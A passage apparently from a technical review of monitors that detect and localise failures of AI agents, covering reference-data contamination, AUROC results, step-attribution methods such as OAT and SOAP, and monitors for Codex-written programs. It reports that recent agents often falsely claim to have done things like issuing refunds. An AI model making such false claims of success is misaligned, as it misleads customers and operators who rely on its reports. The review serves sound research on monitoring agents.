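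To remove the effect of length, Naagarajan and Streif predicted each score from the logarithm of the transcript length and calculated AUROC from the remainder. The activation score's AUROC dropped to 0.679, losing more than a third of its margin over chance. They did not correct for the number of steps, which was a stronger competing predictor than length.

The activation score also did worse on failures in which no tool call returned an error. Many failed episodes contain such an error, which an operator could detect without any reference. On 73 failures without one, tested against 62 successes, the score had an AUROC of 0.624.

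Asking another language model whether the agent succeeded did not help. The model judged 99% of the episodes to be failures. Ranking the episodes by the probability that the model assigned to the failure answer did slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.433. This test used one model and one prompt, but in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tried five models and several prompts on a later version of the benchmark, and none exceeded 0.65. The transcript often does not show whether the database ended up in the right state.

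### Two results for the same episodes

The tests of reference data used an older set of 165 episodes, in which GPT-4o played the customer and the agent succeeded in 21 of them. The activation score has two reported AUROC values on this set, 0.842 and 0.781.

The higher figure comes from building the reference from all 21 successes and then scoring those same successes against it. Each success pulls the average towards itself, so it looks more normal than a new success would. For example, with only two successes, at 0 and 10, each lies 5 from the average. If one is held out, the reference is just the other, which is 10 away. Holding out each of the 21 successes before scoring it gives 0.781, which is the better estimate for new episodes. The same change lowers the text score from 0.857 to 0.805.

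In the older set, success is also correlated with domain. Airline episodes make up 16 of the 21 successes, and retail episodes make up 110 of the 144 failures. A monitor that flagged every retail episode and no airline episode would have an AUROC of 0.76 without detecting anything about the agent's behaviour. Some of the performance in the tests below may therefore come from telling airline conversations from retail ones. This is less of a concern for the 660 episodes, where the activation score worked about equally well within each domain.

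### Adding failures to the reference

To simulate contamination, Naagarajan and Streif added one, two, five or nine failed episodes to the 21 successes and recalculated both references. They repeated this 50 times for each level with different failures and averaged the results.

| Failures in the reference | Activation score, AUROC | Text score, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.842 | 0.857 |
| 4.5% | 0.846 | 0.852 |
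| 8.7% | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| 19.2% | 0.848 | 0.816 |
| 30% | 0.849 | 0.753 |

The activation score rose slightly, but the change is far too small to be meaningful with only 21 successes. The text score fell by 0.104.

Naagarajan and Streif attribute the difference to what each reference averages. The activation reference averages over steps, and an agent that gives up usually behaves normally until it stops. Failed episodes in this set had about five steps on average. If 30 episodes have five steps each and nine of them end with one abnormal step, 9 of the 150 steps, or 6%, are abnormal. The text reference has one entry per episode, so the same nine failures make up 30% of it, and each entry includes the give-up message. The activation reference does not dilute every failure this way, because 27 of the 144 failures consisted of a single action.

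The formula probably helps too, because z describes normal behaviour with one average and one spread for each activation. Added failures can move the average and widen the spread, but they cannot create a second, separate region of normal behaviour. In a monitor that estimates density, a few similar failures can make a whole type of failure look normal, as in the mug robot example. If added failures only doubled the spread of every activation, all the z scores would halve and their ranking would stay the same.

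The test only covered references with up to 30% failures. A reference built from all the episodes in this set would contain 87% failures, so the test does not show how it would perform.

### Monitors that tolerate contamination less well

Many other monitors are much more sensitive to failures in the reference data. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (Bershtman and Cohen, 2026) compared detectors on 47 datasets, once with clean reference data and once with anomalies left in. With anomalies left in, average AUROC fell from 0.851 to 0.739 for a detector that measures distance to the nearest reference examples, and from 0.829 to 0.654 for one that compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. It fell only from 0.796 to 0.764 for Isolation Forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a point from the rest. The two versions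 also divided the data differently, so contamination may not account for all of each drop.

A nearest-neighbour detector is vulnerable to even a single failure in the reference, because every similar failure then has a close match. A detector that compares against an average of many examples is less affected, because adding one more barely moves the average.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, found a similar pattern in data from a water treatment testbed. They added recorded attacks to the normal data in amounts of 1% to 10%. Detectors based on distance or local density degraded most, while several that summarise the data as a whole, for example with histograms, stayed relatively stable.

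Even small amounts of contamination can make monitors of software logs less accurate. *ContraLog* (2026) describes a monitor that learns from normal sequences of log messages. It did moderately worse with up to 2% contamination, and its F1 score fell to 62% at 5%. The activation score stayed stable at 30% contamination, but that result covers only one formula and one kind of failure, so it may not hold for other monitors.

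### What contamination does to the threshold

AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the test could not measure how many detections a monitor loses when unnoticed failures in the calibration data raise its threshold.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano measured this on six image datasets in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025). When outliers made up 5% of the calibration data, the false alarm rate was 0.4%, below the 1% they aimed for. With the same score and a threshold set from clean data, the detector caught almost twice as many outliers.

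Checking a few examples by hand recovered most of the loss. Bashari and colleagues labelled the 50 calibration examples with the highest scores and removed those that really were outliers. The detector then caught 1.79 times as many outliers as with the contaminated threshold, compared with 1.96 times for fully clean data. Removing the highest-scoring examples without checking them also discarded unusual but normal ones and raised the false alarm rate to 3.6%. An operator of customer-service agents could do the same by reviewing the most unusual of the supposed successes before setting the threshold.

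### Smaller and outdated references

Naagarajan and Streif also rebuilt the reference from random selections of the 21 successes. The activation score's average AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.84 with as few as five successes and was 0.803 with three. The text score fell further, from 0.857 to 0.776. An agent that solved arithmetic problems with a calculator succeeded often enough for them to test larger references. Its activation score was 0.678 with three successes and 0.702 with 50, and almost all of the gain came from the first ten.

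These results probably make small references look better than they are. The older retail set had only five successes. With all five in the reference, the activation score had an AUROC of 0.715 on retail episodes. When each success was held out of the reference before being scored, AUROC fell to 0.473, slightly below chance. The 0.715 is therefore poor evidence that five successes are enough for a reference. Five are also too few to measure AUROC reliably, so the 0.473 does not prove that the score is useless with a reference that small.

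A small reference also limits how low a false alarm rate the monitor can guarantee. A conformal threshold set from N successes cannot guarantee a rate below 1/(N + 1), which is 4.5% for 21 successes and 1.5% for 64. An operator may be able to estimate the average successful step from a few episodes but still need hundreds to set a threshold that guarantees very few false alarms.

To test the effect of an outdated reference, the researchers changed the airline agent from always picking the most likely next word to picking with some randomness. They recorded 150 new episodes, 41 of them successful. The monitor's AUROC was 0.818 for the original agent and 0.793 for the changed agent scored against the old reference. Rebuilding the reference from the changed agent's successes brought it back up to 0.814.

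This is a mild form of ageing, because the model and the tasks stayed the same. Part of the drop may also come from how the successes were scored. The new successes were not in the old reference, so they lacked the advantage the original successes seem to have had. Rebuilding the reference may have restored it. Naagarajan and Streif caution that a reference does not carry over cleanly to a different agent, and they recommend recalibrating for each deployment and checking the reference periodically.

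### What labelled failures added

Naagarajan and Streif also tested labelled reference data on the same 165 episodes. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on each episode's average activations and its outcome. The probe's AUROC was 0.793, and they conclude that it did worse than the success-only distance, at 0.842. But the probe was scored only on episodes it had not trained on, so the fairer comparison is with the distance's AUROC of 0.781, which is about equal to the probe's.

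Neither comparison is strong evidence about the value of labels. The probe had to fit 4,096 weights, one for each activation, from 21 successful and 144 failed episodes, with about a fifth of the episodes left out of each round of training. The distance needs only an average and a spread for each activation, which can be estimated from every step of the successful episodes. The two methods also summarise an episode differently, with the probe using its average step and the distance its most unusual one.

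With more labelled episodes, classifiers can do much better. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) recorded 50 attempts at each task by three more capable agents. They represented each attempt by the text of the agent's actions and the responses to them. On customer-service tasks, the best classifiers trained on about 33 labelled attempts at a single task had an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93 on other attempts at that task. Each comparison stayed within one task, so a classifier could not improve its score by recognising which tasks were difficult. However, Gill and colleagues did not test a success-only monitor with the same signals, so it is unknown how much the failures contributed.

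In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared all three kinds of reference data using the same signals. They recorded teams of agents that analysed stocks or wrote research reports, and described each episode by 16 features, such as the number of steps and the time taken. The best monitor of each kind had the following accuracy:

| Reference data | Stock analysis | Research and writing |
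|---|---|---|
| Normal and anomalous episodes, labelled | 98% | 95% |
| Normal episodes only | 96% | 90% |
| All episodes, unlabelled | 85% | 83% |

The order is what theory would suggest, and leaving out the anomalous episodes made detection only slightly worse. But Pathak and colleagues counted an episode as anomalous if the agents left the expected path, used the same agent or tool twice, or logged an error, even if the user got a good answer. Many of their features measure almost the same things as these criteria. The table therefore compares ways of detecting departures from a prescribed path, which are closer to novelty than to failure.

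### How many alarms would be correct

Failures made up 87% of the older set, so almost any alarm was likely to be correct. Naagarajan and Streif calculated what would happen if failures were rarer. They used a version of the monitor that combines activations, text and tool errors. At a false alarm rate of 10%, it detects 63.2% of failures. If 5% of episodes fail, its precision is

(0.632 × 0.05) / (0.632 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.25

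The table shows the same calculation for 10,000 episodes.

| Failure rate | Failures | Failures detected | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 316 | 950 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 100 | 63 | 990 | 0.06 |

Halving the false alarm rate to 5% lowers the detection rate only to 57.6%, and raises precision to 0.38 when 5% of episodes fail and to 0.10 when 1% fail. For half of all alarms to be correct when 1% of episodes fail, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.6% while the detection rate stayed the same. Setting a conformal threshold that strict requires more than 150 successful episodes.

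Reviewing flagged episodes can still save work. At a failure rate of 5%, a reviewer who read only the 1,266 flagged episodes (13% of the log) would find 63% of the failures.

### Agents that claim to have finished

More recent agents succeed much more often and fail differently. Advani examined episodes from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on the later version of the airline and retail tasks. The agents succeeded 78% of the time. In 45% of airline failures and 47% of retail failures, the agent claimed to have done something it had not done, such as issuing a refund. It admitted that it could not finish, or handed the customer over, in only 38% of airline failures and 28% of retail failures. The remaining failures were ambiguous.

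An unchecked log from these agents would contain about 22% failures, which is within the range of the contamination test but not enough to make the log a safe reference. The activation score tolerated failures that were normal until the agent gave up, and nobody has shown that it tolerates false claims of success equally well. Such claims may also be harder for a monitor to detect, because the agent finishes the conversation as it would after a real success.

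Labelled data can help here. Advani trained simple classifiers on the words in successful episodes and false claims, and the classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside the training data. False claims made up about 7% of these episodes. When one classifier flagged the top 10% of episodes, it caught 72% of the false claims, and half of its alarms were correct. The classifiers relied on vocabulary specific to each domain, and their AUROC fell to 0.70 or below when they were trained on one domain and tested on the other.

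### Always naming the first or last step

A monitor can also try to identify the step where an episode went wrong. For a harmful action, Naagarajan and Streif replay the episode and find the first change that makes the goal unreachable. An omission has no such step, so by convention they label the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the last step.

This convention inflates the accuracy of the trivial rule of always choosing the last step. In the older set, that rule was correct for 88% of the 8B agent's airline failures, while choosing the step with the highest activation score was correct for 53%. For the same agent's retail failures, the figures were 96% and 12%. For a 70B Llama agent, which attempted only the airline tasks, they were 67% and 31%. On the retail tasks, even choosing a step at random would have been correct 31% of the time, compared with 12% for the activation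 score, so a score that helps to rank episodes can still be a poor guide to the labelled step.

The rule of always naming the last step loses its advantage when agents fail by doing something harmful. Another small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, did so in 15 of its 47 airline failures, and the rule was correct for only 15% of the 47. On 38 failures where replay had confirmed the harmful step, the best rule based on position alone was correct 44% of the time, compared with 43% for a random choice.

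In other collections, the faulty step tends to come earlier. Who&When contains failed episodes from teams of agents, with the mistake in each episode labelled. Always choosing the first step gives the right answer in 16% of episodes with algorithm-generated teams, and always choosing the last does so in 12% of episodes with hand-built teams. Naagarajan and Streif therefore propose taking the accuracy of any method for naming the faulty step and subtracting the accuracy of the best positional rule (first, middle or last). A method that is correct for 90% of the retail failures would score −6 points.

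## Language agents: finding the step that caused a failure

When an agent fails, its operator needs to know which step to fix. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) named this task automated failure attribution and released the Who&When dataset. Annotators labelled the decisive error in each of its 184 episodes, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They had to judge this from the log because they couldn't rerun the episode with a perfect correction. The 126 episodes with algorithm-generated teams have at most ten steps each, while the 58 with hand-built teams average 52.

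OAT, published in July 2026, learns only from successful episodes, while SOAP, published in October 2026, learns only from failed episodes in which nobody has marked the faulty step. Both methods score every step and treat the highest-scoring one as the most likely cause of the failure.

### Learning how successful episodes unfold

In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built OAT to learn from successful episodes because normal operation produces them as a by-product, whereas an expert may need hours to find the fault in a failed one. They ran an agent on tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for tool use, and collected 103 successful episodes. They trained the model on about 80% of these and used the rest to help set its threshold.

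1. A language model reads the episode. OAT averages the model's activations over each step and condenses them into a list of 64 numbers, h.
2. OAT draws a smooth curve X through these lists. A small network f, trained on the successes, determines how a hidden state z changes as the curve moves.
3. OAT converts the hidden state back into a reconstruction ĥ of each step's activations.

If u is the fraction of the episode that has passed, the hidden state is

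z(u) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵘ f(v, z(v)) dX(v)

and the score of a step is its reconstruction error:

e = ‖h − ĥ‖²

As in SelfOracle, a large error is a sign of novelty, meaning that the agent's activations are changing in a way that is unusual for a successful episode. The curve passes through the step being scored, so OAT reconstructs that step instead of forecasting it. OAT also needs the episode's total length to calculate u, so it can examine finished episodes but can't monitor an agent at runtime.

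To test OAT, Yeh and colleagues marked every step that contributed to failure in 88 failed MCP-Atlas episodes. AUROC here is the probability that a marked step scores higher than an unmarked step in the same episode.

| Method | MCP-Atlas | Who&When |
|---|---|---|
| OAT | 0.629 | 0.758 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.589 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 0.515 | 0.584 |
| One step chosen at random | 0.529 | 0.547 |

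Isolation Forest scored each step on its own, so its result suggests that following the whole episode adds only about 0.04. When each method named its three most suspicious steps, OAT and Isolation Forest had nearly equal F1 scores of 0.420 and 0.411. GPT-5 did no better than chance on MCP-Atlas, but AUROC disadvantages GPT-5 because the model only listed suspicious steps and did not rank every step.

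The Who&When result is surprisingly high for a model trained on a different agent and different tasks. It isn't directly comparable with the MCP-Atlas result, since Who&When labels one step per episode and MCP-Atlas can label several. Yeh and colleagues also adjusted the Who&When activations to resemble those from MCP-Atlas, using statistics from all the failed episodes they were about to score. The adjustment used no labels, but it means that this version of OAT did not rely on successes alone. When they excluded each episode from the statistics used to adjust it, OAT did worse and was roughly level with GPT-5.

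### Consequences that look worse than causes

At step 1 of one MCP-Atlas episode, the agent overlooked the tool it needed, and at step 11 it reported that it could not open the file. OAT gave step 1 a low score and step 11 a very high one. Yeh and colleagues point out that an agent in a successful episode may also say it has no suitable tool before it finds another way. Admitting failure is much less common in successful episodes, so it looks more abnormal than the mistake that led to it.

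OAT does not always make this error. When another agent invented the name of the oldest hospital in the United States, OAT scored that step higher than the final answer that relied on it. But across Who&When, OAT's highest-scoring step came after the decisive error about half the time. In the other half, it came at or before the error, which Yeh and colleagues take as a sign that OAT finds where failures begin. However, a step flagged before the error is also a miss. They acknowledge that detecting an anomaly is not the same as finding a cause.

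A mistake's effects can become visible long after the mistake itself, as Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) also note in *MASPrism*. In one Who&When episode, a team of agents had to find the cheapest way to mail a DVD to Colombia. At step 8, the web-browsing agent ignored an instruction to look up DHL, opened a FedEx form and returned it empty. The coordinating agent recorded the FedEx price as found. The team then repeated itself without progress for 65 steps and ended with a long page of useless search results. A method that scores each step separately can easily pick that last page as the cause of the failure.

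### Learning from failures with no step marked

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOAP to deal with this problem. Its first stage finds unusual steps, and its second passes suspicion back to the steps that those steps depend on.

The first stage starts with a language model's average activations v for every step in the failed reference episodes. A singular value decomposition finds the directions that account for most of these activations. Since most steps are ordinary even in a failed episode, the leading directions mainly describe ordinary behaviour. SOAP takes a band of neighbouring directions from the first 20 and calculates q, the average squared length of v along them. The score is

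S = 1/q

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A step with little in common with ordinary steps has a small q and therefore a high score.

The second stage uses the language model's attention, which indicates how much the model draws on each earlier step when it reads a later one. For each step, SOAP computes B, the average score of the later steps that depend on it, weighted by the strength of that dependence. The final score is

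S + γB

where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

In one episode, an agent submitted code that tried to loop over an empty search result, and the next step was the crash message. The first stage scored the code 17.44 and the crash message 21.64 (in thousandths), so on its own it would have picked the crash message. With γ at 0.6, the second stage raised the code's score to 17.44 + 0.6 × 21.64 = 30.42. The crash message stayed at 21.64 because SOAP had not linked any later step to it, so SOAP correctly identified the code as the cause. In the DVD episode, the same correction moved the top score from the last step to step 8, though the margin was only 2.74 to 2.65.

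Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues object that OAT's success-only data contain no sign of the decisive error, so OAT can learn only what success looks like. They add that someone has to verify the successful examples and replace them as agents and tasks change.

However, the first stage of SOAP also detects departures from ordinary behaviour. Its reference data contains mistakes, but the steps where they occur are not labelled. A mistake that recurred in many reference episodes could shape the directions that SOAP treats as ordinary, just as slipping mugs came to look normal in the mug robot's log. Failed episodes may still be useful because they show how agents behave on the tasks they struggle with. But SOAP's information about what a mistake looks like comes largely from a separate set of labelled episodes, which Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used to choose the band of directions and other settings.

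### SOAP's lead over OAT

The table shows how often each method's top-ranked step was the decisive error, then how often the decisive error was among its top three. Both methods used activations from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. CORRECT-Error and TraceElephant are other collections of failed episodes. TraceElephant has two parts, one produced by the CaptainAgent system and the other by Magentic-One.

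| Episodes | SOAP: top step / top three | OAT: top step / top three |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated teams | 47.6% / 74.6% | 16.7% / 56.7% |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | 34.5% / 42.5% | 10.1% / 25.8% |
| CORRECT-Error | 61.8% / 79.6% | 56.5% / 74.6% |
| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | 35.7% / 63.6% | 15.4% / 53.0% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 23.2% / 32.6% | 18.8% / 32.2% |

SOAP's top step was right more often than OAT's in every collection. On the first, OAT did slightly worse than always choosing the longest step, which was right 19% of the time. The Magentic-One result is much weaker evidence, because the 4.4-point gap amounts to only two of the 46 test episodes. SOAP's accuracy there varied by about that much when the researchers split the episodes differently.

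Scoring only the top step also puts OAT at a disadvantage, because Yeh and colleagues designed it to return a set of steps that contributed to the failure. With three steps allowed, SOAP's lead over OAT shrinks from 31 points to 18 on the algorithm-generated teams and almost vanishes on Magentic-One. A developer willing to read three steps would gain much less from SOAP than the main comparison suggests.

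SOAP also had an advantage in tuning. For each collection, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues set aside a fifth of the episodes and used the step labels in them to choose the layer of activations, the band of directions, γ and two attention settings. With 20 directions, each layer has 210 possible bands. They used OAT with its recommended settings and applied a single version, trained on MCP-Atlas, to every collection.

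The tuning labels contain a lot of information. On the algorithm-generated teams, a simple classifier trained only on these labels, from about 25 episodes, found the decisive error 43.9% of the time, close to SOAP's 47.6%. On the hand-built teams, with about half as many labelled episodes, the classifier reached 20.7%, well below SOAP's 34.5%. SOAP also uses the labels, and it makes better use of them than the classifier does when there are few.

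The second stage, which passes suspicion back, also accounts for some of the lead. It raised SOAP's accuracy on the algorithm-generated teams by 8.5 points, from 39.2%, but added at most 2.3 points in the other four collections. This stage does not depend on whether the reference episodes succeeded or failed, so it could in principle start from OAT's scores, though neither paper tested that combination.

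### Changing only the reference data

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also ran SOAP with other reference data, choosing its settings again each time. They used 50 successful and 50 failed MCP-Atlas episodes from the same agent, which makes this a much cleaner test of successes against failures. They also tried random directions, which contain no information from any episode. The table shows accuracy on Who&When with activations from two language models, Qwen3.5-9B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

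| Reference data | Algorithm-generated teams: Qwen / DeepSeek | Hand-built teams: Qwen / DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Failures from Who&When | 47.6% / 45.5% | 34.5% / 28.7% |
| Failures from MCP-Atlas | 42.9% / 44.4% | 28.7% / 32.2% |
| Successes from MCP-Atlas | 38.1% / 40.2% | 28.7% / 29.9% |
| Random directions | 33.3% / 36.5% | 25.3% / 27.6% |

With MCP-Atlas as the reference data, failed episodes beat successful ones by between four and five points on the algorithm-generated teams, or about three of the 63 test episodes. On the hand-built teams, the difference was zero with one model and 2.3 points with the other. Failed episodes may make a slightly better reference for SOAP, but the evidence is weak.

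The choice between successes and failures as reference data cannot explain most of SOAP's lead over OAT. With successes as its reference, SOAP still reached 38.1%, more than twice OAT's 16.7%. With random directions, which use nothing learned from the reference data, it reached 33.3%. Over half of the original 31-point gap therefore remains without that learning, and must come from the tuning, the second stage and other differences in method.

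Another test used only the steps before the decisive error as the reference, since these should be mostly sound, and compared them with an equally large random sample of all steps. On the algorithm-generated teams, using only the earlier steps gave worse results with Qwen (36.5% against 39.7%) and better results with DeepSeek (45.0% against 39.2%). If mistakes in the reference helped much, removing them should have made the results worse with both models.

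The researchers also ran the same kinds of agent teams with GPT-4o to produce new episodes, and kept both the successes and the failures. With all of these episodes as the reference, SOAP reached 46.6% using Qwen, almost the same as with failures alone, but only 38.1% using DeepSeek.

A reference built from the same agents' successes on the same kinds of task as the test failures is still missing. Who&When contains only failures, so it could not supply one, but a company could run that comparison using its own logs.

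Some methods need no reference episodes and instead ask a language model to find the mistake. In ErrorProbe, a model analyses the episode and then checks its own diagnosis. With GPT-5, ErrorProbe reached 49.2% accuracy on the algorithm-generated teams, slightly above SOAP. With the older GPT-4o it reached 38.6%, so models newer than GPT-5 may do better still. On the much longer episodes from hand-built teams, it reached only 16.1% with GPT-5, less than half of SOAP's accuracy.

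### Manufacturing failures

Researchers who introduce an error into a good trajectory know which step is at fault, so they get labelled failures without the slow work of reading real ones.

*TrajAD* describes a collection of 31,742 damaged trajectories, each paired with its undamaged original. In some, the agent gives a tool the wrong input and carries on. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to say whether a trajectory was anomalous and where the first error occurred. On new examples, it named the right step and gave a matching description of the error 53.75% of the time. Models without this training scored at most 9.07%.

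About a third of the damaged trajectories still complete the task, but with wasted steps, such as cleaning the same object twice. A detector trained on them therefore learns to flag some successes. Flagging these may be worthwhile if wasted steps matter, but it is a different task from detecting failures.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) used manufactured anomalies more sparingly. Its model trained on 5,752 good trajectories, learning to reconstruct a sequence of steps and match it to the user's request. GPT-5 inserted one to three unsuitable steps into other good trajectories, such as closing the music app halfway through a request about music. These altered trajectories helped set the threshold and formed part of the test.

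Trajectory Guard scored an F1 of 0.92 on the manufactured test, but inserting steps makes a trajectory longer, so the model may have detected some of the anomalies by their length. It evaluates a trajectory as a whole and cannot identify the faulty step.

The model also flagged 92% of the failures in Who&When. That test included no successful episodes, so the false alarm rate is unknown, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Advani found that the model raises more false alarms on good trajectories of more than ten steps, because they are harder to reconstruct. Who&When episodes average about 20 steps, so their length may account for some of the alarms.

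In *StepFinder*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on failures in which the faulty step was labelled. The classifier scores each step using its text, the name of the agent that took it, and the steps before and after, and adjusts each score for the step's position. They report that it beat the strongest alternative on Who&When by 4.8 points on the algorithm-generated teams and 10.4 on the hand-built ones.

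Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe StepFinder's training data as artificially damaged trajectories. When they retrained StepFinder, it performed much worse, finding 15.9% of the decisive errors on the algorithm-generated teams and 13.3% on the hand-built ones. They had replaced the model that turns text into numbers so that every method used the same activations, which may have put StepFinder at a disadvantage.

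### Whether manufactured failures resemble real ones

An agent that makes a real mistake may notice it and recover. In the *TrajAD* data, the language model that completed each damaged trajectory was told to stay consistent with the error, which rules out many natural recoveries. Reviewers agreed with the labeled location of the error in 94.5% of a sample of 500. This confirms that the labels are accurate, but it doesn't show that agents actually fail in these ways.

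The position of an inserted error can also reveal it. The researchers favoured steps in the middle of a trajectory, and in early experiments models located the right step about 71.5% of the time, often without identifying what was wrong. The researchers therefore also required a matching description of the error. Learning where researchers tend to put errors would not help a detector on real failures.

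*TrajAD* tested its detector only on manufactured anomalies, and even on these it had difficulty locating errors in an unfamiliar kind of task. One version of the detector was trained without any tasks in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated environment, then tested on those tasks. It detected anomalies almost as well as a version trained on them, but located the error 38.25% of the time, compared with 52.54%.

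In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) created more realistic failures by inserting an error into a step and letting the agents continue. They kept the episode only if the task failed, which excluded errors the agents recovered from. They also labelled real failures by replaying them. A language model that knew the right answer suggested a correction for each step in turn, and they labelled the first step whose correction led to success as the decisive error.

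They trained Qwen3-8B on more than 2,000 episodes of both kinds. Its accuracy on Who&When rose from 5.6% to 37.3% on the algorithm-generated teams and from 3.5% to 20.7% on the hand-built ones. Partly manufactured training data can therefore help diagnose real failures, though the experiment does not show how much each kind contributed. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model without this training, did about as well, with 38.8% and 19.0%.

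A small set of real failures may be more useful than a large manufactured one. The simple classifier that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues trained on about 25 labelled episodes scored 43.9% on the algorithm-generated teams, while StepFinder scored 15.9% with activations from the same language model. On TraceElephant's CaptainAgent episodes, the two scored about the same, 18.6% and 18.3%. The classifier's training failures came from the same collection as the test episodes, so they may have helped as much because they were similar to those episodes as because they were real. A team that plans to manufacture failures could first label a few dozen of its own real ones and use them to test whatever it trains.

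## Programs written by AI agents: alarms after harmless changes

Researchers can also cause failures by changing an agent's surroundings. A change that makes one agent fail may be harmless to another, so this method produces harmless novelty as well as failures. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) used it in *Blind to What They Can Fix* to test monitors for programs written by AI agents. These programs follow fixed rules instead of calling a language model at each step. When a monitor raises an alarm, the agent is called back to revise its program.

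The agents wrote programs for five tasks. Two are the arcade games Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers, and Kangaroo, in which a kangaroo climbs between platforms. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt both games so that researchers can easily edit the rules. The other three tasks are playing the survival game Craftax, adding and removing servers for an online service, and compiling a daily report from simulated apps (AppWorld). The results below are for programs written by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

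### Scoring failure without a monitor

Each finished program ran for ten episodes under each change. Separate Codex sessions wrote most of the changes without access to the programs or their results. The researchers kept a change only if the task could still be done.

An independent evaluator then compared the program's average score under the change, J⁻, with its average in the original environment, J⁰. The program failed if

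J⁻ < ½ J⁰

This formula doesn't use any monitor's output. The limit also allows for chance variation in scores. When Cao and colleagues compared separate sets of unchanged Seaquest episodes, no program's score in one set was less than half its score in another.

The main Seaquest test combined 40 programs with 25 changes, which gave 295 failures and 705 cases where the program kept working. All 40 programs failed when divers swam away from the submarine, and all 40 kept working when enemy submarines replaced the sharks. Swapping the left and right controls made 28 programs fail while the other 12 kept working, so even a monitor that identified this change perfectly would not show which programs had failed.

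### What the general monitor learns from 20 episodes

The general monitor uses the same procedure for every task. In windows of 500 steps, it measures how often each kind of object moves, appears or vanishes, and how each recorded number changes. It stores the range of each statistic over 20 reference episodes of the program and keeps only the ranges that also hold in 10 more episodes. If the task has visible successes, such as rescues, the monitor also stores the lowest running count of successes at each point in an episode. It raises an alarm when any statistic leaves its range or the count falls below that minimum.

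Cao and colleagues call the reference episodes normal only in the sense that the environment was unchanged. They describe no filtering by outcome, and in one experiment they deliberately chose episodes with a wide range of outcomes. They excluded programs with low average scores, but not poor episodes from the programs they kept. The monitor therefore has an all-episodes reference, drawn from programs that usually did fairly well.

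### Detecting change and detecting failure

The outcome rule raises an alarm at the end of an episode if the number of successes is below half the program's average in the same 20 reference episodes.

| Task | Monitor | Failures missed | Changed but working programs flagged | Unchanged episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | General monitor | 5% | 69% | 3% |
| Seaquest | Outcome rule | 7% | 11% | 5% |
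| Kangaroo | General monitor | 18% | 58% | 2% |
| Kangaroo | Outcome rule | 9% | 0% | 3% |
| Servers | General monitor | 0% | 52% | 0% |
| Servers | Outcome rule | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for changed programs cover only those in which Codex had also written its own checks. Those checks missed 52% to 64% of the failures, far more than either monitor missed. The two monitors differed little in how many failures they missed. In Kangaroo, for example, the general monitor missed four of 22 and the outcome rule missed two.

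The general monitor also flagged more than half of the programs that still worked. A program counts as flagged if at least five of its ten episodes raise an alarm. If each episode independently had a 3% chance of a false alarm, fewer than one program in 100,000 would be flagged. The changes must therefore have caused the alarms.

Some of these alarms may have been useful, because a program that lost 40% of its performance still counts as working. The table covers 332 working cases in Seaquest, 48 of which kept between 50% and 70% of their original performance. But even if the general monitor flagged all 48, it must also have flagged about 64% of the cases that kept 70% or more.

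Of the Seaquest cases that the general monitor flagged, 36% were failures, compared with 29.5% of all 1,000 cases. Of the cases that the outcome rule flagged, 82% were failures.

### Structural statistics and the success count

Cao and colleagues also ran the two parts of the general monitor separately on all the Seaquest cases.

| Part of the monitor | Failing programs flagged | Working programs flagged | Unchanged episodes flagged |
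|---|---|---|---|
| Structural statistics only | 94% | 71% | 2.6% |
| Success count only | 65% | 10% | 0.9% |
| Both | 97% | 73% | 3% |

Nearly all the alarms on working programs came from the structural statistics. Replacing sharks with enemy submarines changes how often each kind of object appears, even if the program rescues as many divers as before.

Some structural statistics are relevant to the task. When divers swam away, one program went from 3.6 rescues per episode to none. The number of divers on board changed so rarely that this statistic fell outside its range within 1,500 steps. But the monitor treats this statistic like any other, so it raises the same alarm when sharks are missing as when rescues stop.

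The monitor's success count caught 65% of the failures, while the outcome rule caught 93%. The choice of reference data probably explains much of this gap. The monitor compares the count with the worst reference episode, and the programs averaged only about two rescues per episode. If even one reference episode had no rescues, the minimum is zero and no later episode can fall below it. The outcome rule uses the average, which one bad episode in 20 can lower by at most 5%.

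The outcome rule also has a built-in advantage, because its limit of half the usual successes closely matches the study's definition of failure. Its results show that the success count in single episodes tracks the evaluator's ten-episode score, but not that the rule can predict a failure, since it raises an alarm only after an episode has gone badly.

The rule did catch one kind of failure that the general monitor missed. When the submarine had no spare lives, three programs failed, and the general monitor flagged none of them. Play probably looked ordinary until the game ended early.

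Codex could distinguish change from failure when it examined recordings afterwards. It was given unlabelled Seaquest episodes and judged whether the game had changed and whether its program was failing. For episodes with harmless changes, it reported a change in 91% but a failure in 9%. When the program was failing, Codex reported a change in every episode and a failure in 94%.

### The cost of unnecessary alarms

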